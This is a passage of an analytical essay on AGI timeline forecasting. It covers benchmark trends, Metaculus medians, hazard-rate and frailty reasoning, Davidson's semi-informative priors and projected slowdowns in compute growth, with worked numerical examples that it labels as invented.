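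The two views lead to different predictions. If Demski's shorter timeline is right, methods much like today's should within a few years produce the abilities that didn't come with fluency. He expected the models of 2027 to do many of the things that make a bright PhD student interesting. A forecaster who decides after every such success that the task needed little general intelligence can't learn from any of them. The fair way to allow for the missing update is to say beforehand how likely it is that the task can be done without general intelligence.

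### Benchmarks and Metaculus in 2025 and 2026

Scores on two difficult benchmarks rose quickly in this period. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score was about 0.5% at its release in March 2026, 30% on 24 July and 63% in early September on the foundation's standard setup. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports a rise from about 5% in July 2025 to 98% in September 2026 on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

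Such jumps can happen even when progress is steady. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a model with GPT-5's capability of 2.65 would score 11% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3.0 and a slope of 6. If capability rose by 0.55 units a year, the best model would score 77% a year later and 99% the year after. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A sudden rise on one new test is therefore much weaker evidence of faster progress than a sudden rise in the overall index.

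Meanwhile, forecasters on Metaculus became more cautious about one milestone. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for the date of a "weakly general" AI, and a companion question asks about the first general AI system. The medians have moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | not available |
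| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Latest | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus' median date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. It has since moved almost a year earlier. The August 2025 figure comes from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the July 2026 figures from Metaculus' list of AGI questions at the time, and the latest from its current list.

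The simplest explanation for the delay is that the question isn't about ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath or general intelligence as such. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires one system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
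- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions, such as WinoGrande, which ask what an ambiguous word refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

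The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers and describe what it is doing in the game. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly say they have one. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

Some of these requirements are now easy to meet, and Ho and colleagues expect OpenAI's o1 and o3 models to do very well on WinoGrande. But a model trained on much of the internet may have seen more than ten SAT exams, and a company has little reason to train its best model on a 1980s video game to settle a forecasting question. These obstacles have almost nothing to do with S or I, so higher scores on other tests do little to remove them.

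Forecasters had also become more pessimistic about AI in general. Longterm Wiki summarises a January 2026 podcast episode that attributes the later forecasts in the second half of 2025 to the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, the limits of giving models more time to think, and the unsolved problem of continual learning. This pessimism may explain why forecasts moved later between August and October 2025. It can't be the main explanation for the changes over the following nine months, because it would have moved the forecasts for both milestones later. Instead, the median for the first general AI moved eight months earlier, while the median for weakly general AI moved ten months later.

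The missing update doesn't explain the forecasts from those nine months either. If forecasters had decided that AI can pass tests without being generally intelligent, the question made up of tests should have moved earlier relative to the other one. The best explanation for the opposite movements is therefore something specific to the weakly general question, most likely its criteria. Part of the delay came from time passing without a qualifying system, which is itself evidence.

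Since July 2026 both medians have moved earlier, one by about one year and the other by about two. This is consistent with the September benchmark results having raised forecasters' estimates of a shared factor. But other news from those months could have had the same effect, and Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had already moved to an earlier date in the spring. Four readings are too few to tell these causes apart.

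The Metaculus forecasts also don't fit together very well. On a third question, the median time from weakly general AI to superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 forecast for weakly general AI puts superintelligence at the start of 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI. Medians don't have to add up, and only 357 people have answered the third question, compared with about 1,900 for the first general AI. But someone who uses all three forecasts should decide which one to trust before relying on the others.

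### Newman's indicators

Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from around the start of 2025, lists signs the public could watch to tell a slow path to AGI from a fast one. Newman defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On his slow path, AI in 2035 matters about as much in daily life as the smartphone. Even on the fast path, he has a hard time imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky developments.

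The indicators differ in whether they carry information about the scaling factor S, the ideas factor I or both:

| Indicator | Informative about | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model is much better in many areas at once | S | Only the scale has changed |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and gets harder to trick as its reasoning improves | Mainly S | Nobody had to invent a separate remedy |
| At least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | I | It counts new ideas directly |
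| Training for reasoning also works on tasks without clear right answers | S or I | It depends on whether developers needed a new technique |
| Agents do long, open-ended work, and ordinary users adopt them | Both | Larger models or new ideas could make this possible |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Neither directly | It shows growth in compute and the confidence of investors |

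Newman thinks AI's speed-up of AI research is probably the most important question, but doubts that people outside the leading companies will be able to see it.

To update S and I together, a forecaster multiplies the weight of each of the four worlds in the earlier table by the probability of the observation in that world, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, the larger model has a probability of 0.6 if S is true and 0.2 if S is false. The breakthrough has a probability of 0.6 if I is true and 0.2 if I is false. Useful agents have a probability of 0.8 if both factors are true, 0.6 if only one is, and 0.2 if neither is.

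| Observation | S | I | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Much better larger model | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Breakthrough | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Useful agents | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Useful agents raise the AGI forecast the most but give the least information about which factor is responsible. To tell the factors apart, the forecaster needs to know what the developers changed. Wiblin attributes the useful coding agents of early 2026 to more of the same inputs, an explanation that supports S more than I. In this example, someone who became certain of S after seeing the agents would lower the probability of I from 0.39 to 0.31.

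Newman's list needs some care because several indicators overlap. It has separate entries for the adoption of agents, the use of AI for long tasks and adoption beyond enthusiasts, but one improvement in reliability could produce all three. Newman also notes that habit and regulation could keep adoption slow while AI improves quickly, so poor sales of agents should lower the probability of the fast path less than good sales raise it.

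Newman also believes that AGI needs at least several more breakthroughs, even on the fast path. S as defined here is therefore false in both of his scenarios, which differ mainly in how soon the breakthroughs come. A forecaster who gives S a probability of 0.4 can use Newman's indicators but has to add a third scenario, in which AGI arrives without any breakthrough.

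## Updating when a predicted date passes without AGI

Metaculus' forecasts moved later partly because time passed without a qualifying system. For anyone unsure how hard AGI is, a year without it is evidence that it is hard, because such a year is more likely if AGI is hard than if it is easy. This unknown difficulty affects every year in the forecast, just as S affects several milestones.

The relevant quantity is the hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. This differs from, for example, a forecaster's current probability that AGI will arrive in 2035, because arriving in 2035 also requires not arriving earlier.

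### Two possible speeds

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a fast world, where AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and a slow world, where it has a 2% chance. (These numbers are inventions too.) The chance for the first year is

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

Five years then pass without AGI. The probability of this was 0.8⁵ = 0.328 in the fast world and 0.98⁵ = 0.904 in the slow one, so

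P(fast | no AGI for 5 years) = 0.328 / (0.328 + 0.904) = 0.266

and the chance for the sixth year is

0.266 × 0.20 + 0.734 × 0.02 = 0.068

Neither world has changed. The forecaster has only learned which one is more likely to be real.

| Years without AGI | Probability of the fast world | Chance of AGI in the next year | Further years until AGI is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 11% | 9 |
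| 5 | 0.27 | 6.8% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 4.1% | 29 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 2.3% | 34 |

The correct figure for the chance of AGI within 20 years is 66%. Ignoring the link between years and using 11% for each one would give 90%.

The median date moves 16 years later over the first five years without AGI. Forecasters can therefore keep postponing AGI without being dishonest or careless. Even for someone who is certain of a constant yearly chance of AGI, and so learns nothing from waiting, the median always stays the same number of years away.

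Some postponements are suspicious. A commenter replying to *The case for AGI by 2030* compares the heads of AI companies to Elon Musk, who, the commenter says, promised almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was about a year away. If each of ten such promises had at least a 50% chance of coming true when he made it, the chance that all ten would fail was less than 1 in 1,000.

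This test is harder to apply to AGI because the milestone often changes along with the date. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying in January 2025 that he expected "powerful capabilities" in two to three years. A year later, he said that if the exponential trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything in no more than a few years. The second milestone sounds more demanding, so we can't tell from these statements whether his forecast moved.

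### Frailty

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown, hidden differences in risk are called frailty. The frailest patients in a group tend to die first, so the death rate among the survivors can fall even if nobody gets healthier. The same arithmetic applies when a forecaster considers possible worlds instead of patients.

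Usually there are more than two possible speeds. A common choice is to give the unknown yearly rate λ a gamma distribution, which covers all positive values and has a shape a and a rate parameter b. Its mean is a/b. The probability that AGI has not arrived after t years is the average of e^(−λt) over this distribution:

P(no AGI by t) = (b / (b + t))^a

The hazard is the speed at which this probability falls, divided by the probability itself:

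h(t) = a / (b + t)

With a = 1 and b = 10, the hazard starts at 10% a year and falls to 5% after ten years without AGI and 2.5% after thirty. With a = 10 and b = 100, it also starts at 10% but is still 9.1% after ten years. A forecaster with the larger a was surer of the rate to begin with, and so learns less from waiting. Two forecasters who agree on the chance of AGI next year can therefore update by very different amounts after a decade without it.

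In the two-world example, the hazard never falls below 2%, but the gamma distribution has no such floor because it gives some weight to arbitrarily slow worlds. With a = 1 and b = 10, the chance that AGI has not arrived after a century is still 9%.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) uses the same idea to ask what someone should believe if they knew almost nothing about AI except how long people had been trying to build AGI. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much work has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet.

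Forecasters can start from Laplace's rule of succession, which applies to repeated trials with an unknown but constant chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the first trial. If each year after 1956 counts as one trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

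Davidson rejects this result because the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten years. His generalisation has four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, 1/N, which reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone tried
- the number of virtual successes, v, which determines how quickly failures lower the forecast
- the date from which failures count, usually 1956
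- what counts as a trial, for example a calendar year

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1 / (N + n/v) by v gives v / (vN + n), which is the frailty formula with a = v and b = vN.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates how the number of virtual successes in the prior affects the update. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then after 100 failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/200 with one virtual success and 1/110 with ten.

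Davidson favours one virtual success and a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. The table applies his formula to calendar years:

| First-trial probability | Chance for 2021 | Chance for 2026 | AGI by end-2036, as of end-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 0.61% | 0.59% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 1.5% |

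The five years from 2021 to 2025 hardly change the yearly chance in any row. A missed date is strong evidence only against a forecast that made AGI likely by then. For the same reason, Davidson argues that the failure to build AGI so far does not by itself justify a very low forecast. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

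The results also depend on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system, the central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 15%, because compute has grown fast. A year of fourfold growth contains ln 4 / ln 1.01, or about 139, such trials, compared with 41 in a year of 50% growth. Davidson arrives at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, by combining several definitions of a trial and giving a 10% weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

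Epoch AI considers the choice of historical comparisons the most important part of the framework, and it is a subjective one. Davidson looked at ambitious technologies, inventions that transformed work, and mathematical conjectures, among other things, and he calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak. (Epoch AI's explanation gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That is actually the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.)

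One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the approach useless because a "first trial" at AGI is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Restating the probability as a number of years partly answers this objection. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years, so a forecaster can choose the number of years instead. That number is still a guess, but people can compare it with how long other ambitious projects took. Davidson lists 11 such projects, with a median of 75 years.

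A bigger weakness is that the framework ignores how close AI is to AGI, as Davidson acknowledges and Epoch AI repeats. In 2021 and 2022, they thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, because AI was so far from AGI. Now that AI can finish long software tasks, this omission may well make those probabilities too low.

### Why the yearly chance might drop around 2030

In his dialogue with Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen noticed that Demski seemed to expect the yearly chance of AGI to be much lower after about five years. He asked why forecasting AGI should not be like drawing from an urn every year with the same 10% chance of success.

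Demski gives two reasons. The first is that investment in computing clusters has been growing exponentially, which can't continue past 2030 unless something extreme happens, and may already be difficult after 2028. The second is that if nothing spectacular has happened by then, that is some evidence against deep learning as a route to superintelligence. Slower investment growth lowers the chance of success in each possible world, while the evidence against deep learning makes the less promising worlds more likely.

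The example with hypotheses A, B and C shows the size of the second effect. C, AGI by the end of 2032, has a probability of 0.6 if S is true and 0.1 if it is false. If 2032 ends without AGI, S falls from 0.40 to

0.4 × 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.23

A more confident forecaster, who had given C a probability of 0.9 if S is true, would have to lower the probability of S to 0.07. Demski likewise says that the more he expects superintelligence before 2030, the more its absence by then should count against the current approach.

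The two reasons partly work against each other. Suppose investors lose patience in 2029 and the big training runs never happen. The probability of AGI by 2032 would then be lower even if S is true, say 0.3, so the absence of AGI by that date would lower the probability of S only to 0.34. Demski allows for this case, in which the money runs out when one more tenfold increase would have been enough. A forecaster whose predicted date passes without AGI should therefore check how much compute developers used before concluding that the methods are inadequate.

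Benson-Tilsen was not satisfied, because his point that AGI could need any amount of further algorithmic work applies here too. A forecaster who takes every amount seriously should have a forecast without a sudden drop. Demski answered that the money and talent would dry up suddenly, while the evidence about how much compute AGI needs comes in gradually.

A forecaster's yearly chance of AGI can drop suddenly when compute growth slows, even if their belief about how much compute AGI needs is smooth. Suppose they think AGI needs between 0 and 12 more tenfold increases in training compute and consider every amount in this range equally likely. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers cover 0.6 of a tenfold increase annually. The chance of AGI is then 5% in the first year and, if it hasn't arrived by then, 6.3% in the fifth, because the first four years have ruled out the smallest amounts.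 But if growth slows to 50% a year after the fourth year, the chance in the fifth is only 1.8%. The drop would be much smaller for someone who thinks, as Benson-Tilsen does, that AGI depends mainly on missing ideas.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made a similar argument in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He summed it up as "this decade or bust", then softened "bust" to a lower probability of AGI per year. Training compute for the leading systems has grown more than fourfold a year, and he thinks limits on chips, power and the share of the economy spent on training will end this growth by 2030. After that, progress will have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers will already have found the easy improvements.

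Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work, but found it hard to see how this could happen within a few years. These views are hard to reconcile. If the yearly chance after 2030 were 3%, an even chance by the end of 2032 would require a 47% chance by the end of 2030. A forecaster who expects the yearly chance to drop sharply at a certain date, and whose median lies beyond that date, must put nearly half the probability before the drop.

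### Compute projections

In *Slowdown After 2028*, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov argues that funding can't sustain the present growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050. He also expects natural text data to run out around the end of the decade.

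More recent estimates, by Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, suggest a slowdown that is already under way. They concern the size of the largest practical language models, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model:

| Year | Feasible size | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 trillion | – |
| 2026 | 20 trillion | 10 times |
| 2028 | 200 trillion | 3.2 times |
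| 2032 | 2,000 trillion | 1.8 times |

Nesov thinks the year to September 2026 was probably the fastest there will ever be for language models. His figures are very approximate, and a model's size is not the same as the compute used to train it. But if each tenfold increase in size adds equally to the chance of AGI, the amount added each year halves after 2026 and again after 2028. That supports Demski and Patel on the direction of the change and Benson-Tilsen on its shape, which looks more gradual than sudden.

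Wiblin's figures on the supply of chip-printing machines also point to slower growth by about 2030. A slowdown in spending is less certain because, under Nesov's condition, companies can keep spending more if AI earns enough. AI will earn more in the worlds where the methods work. So the slowdown is most likely in the worlds where AI has disappointed, and a forecaster can't assume it equally in every world.

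### Two peaks or one long tail

A falling hazard produces a forecast with a single peak and a long tail. In the two-world example, the probability that AGI arrives in a given year is highest in the first year and falls every year after that. The argument for "by 2030 or much later" may seem to imply a second peak decades away, but a falling hazard doesn't produce one.

A second peak requires the hazard to rise again later, which in turn requires a scenario with a fairly definite date of its own. According to one answer to *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise*, success through ordinary progress in deep learning would create a bump within about two decades, and simulating a whole brain might create another. In the same answer, the need for a major scientific breakthrough doesn't create a bump, because a breakthrough could come at any time.

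A forecast that combines two specific dates may still have only one peak. If a forecaster gives equal weight to two bell curves with the same standard deviation, the combined curve has two peaks only when the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Curves centred on 2030 and 2045 produce two peaks if the standard deviation is five years, but only one if it is ten. Few people could defend a date in the 2040s to within five years, so a single peak with a long tail is usually easier to justify.

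Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast for AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks has this shape. It peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI exists by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The last column of the following table shows what his forecast implies if AI has not reached the milestone before the term begins:

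| US presidential term | Probability today | Probability if it has not happened before |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | – |

In the middle column, the probability falls by almost two thirds after 2033, mostly because the milestone has probably been reached by then. If it hasn't been reached by 2033, the chance of reaching it in the next four years is 35%, down from 49%. People who describe a falling "yearly probability" should say whether it assumes the milestone has not yet been reached, since a planner still waiting in 2033 will need the probability that does.

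### What could raise the hazard

The absence of AGI lowers the hazard only if nothing else changes. If AGI requires several new ideas, researchers may have found some of them during the wait. Suppose three ideas are missing, and researchers are equally likely to be finding them at a rate of one every two years or one every ten. The hazard is about 2% a year after the first year and 9% after the fifth, as ideas accumulate. It then falls to 6% after ten years and 4% after fifteen, because a long wait is evidence for the slow rate. Davidson found a similar rise and fall in models where developers must complete several steps in order.

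AI could also speed up the research itself. In a reply to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters said he expected algorithms to improve faster once AI could do the work of the best programmers. He thought an advance that seemed to belong in 2032 might then come later in the year AI reached that level. If he is right, AI might replace growth in compute as the main source of progress just as that growth slows.

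In the two-world example, it takes only a doubling of the yearly chance in both worlds, to 40% and 4%, to outweigh five years of waiting. The chance for the sixth year is then

0.266 × 0.40 + 0.734 × 0.04 = 0.136

which is higher than the 11% at the start, although the fast world is now much less likely to be the real one.

To keep these effects apart, a forecaster can update at the end of each year without AGI as follows:

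1. Multiply the weight of each possible world by the probability of no AGI in that world, given the compute and staff that developers actually had.
2. Multiply the weights by the probability of the year's other evidence, such as benchmark results, in each world where AGI did not arrive. Then rescale them to add up to 1.
3. Ask whether the chance for the coming year has changed inside each world, for example because investment fell or because AI now does more of the research.
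4. Average these new chances, using the new weights.

Forecasters who skip step 3 will miss any slowdown in compute or speed-up in research. If they skip step 1, they can keep believing that AGI is easy to build no matter how many predicted dates pass without it.
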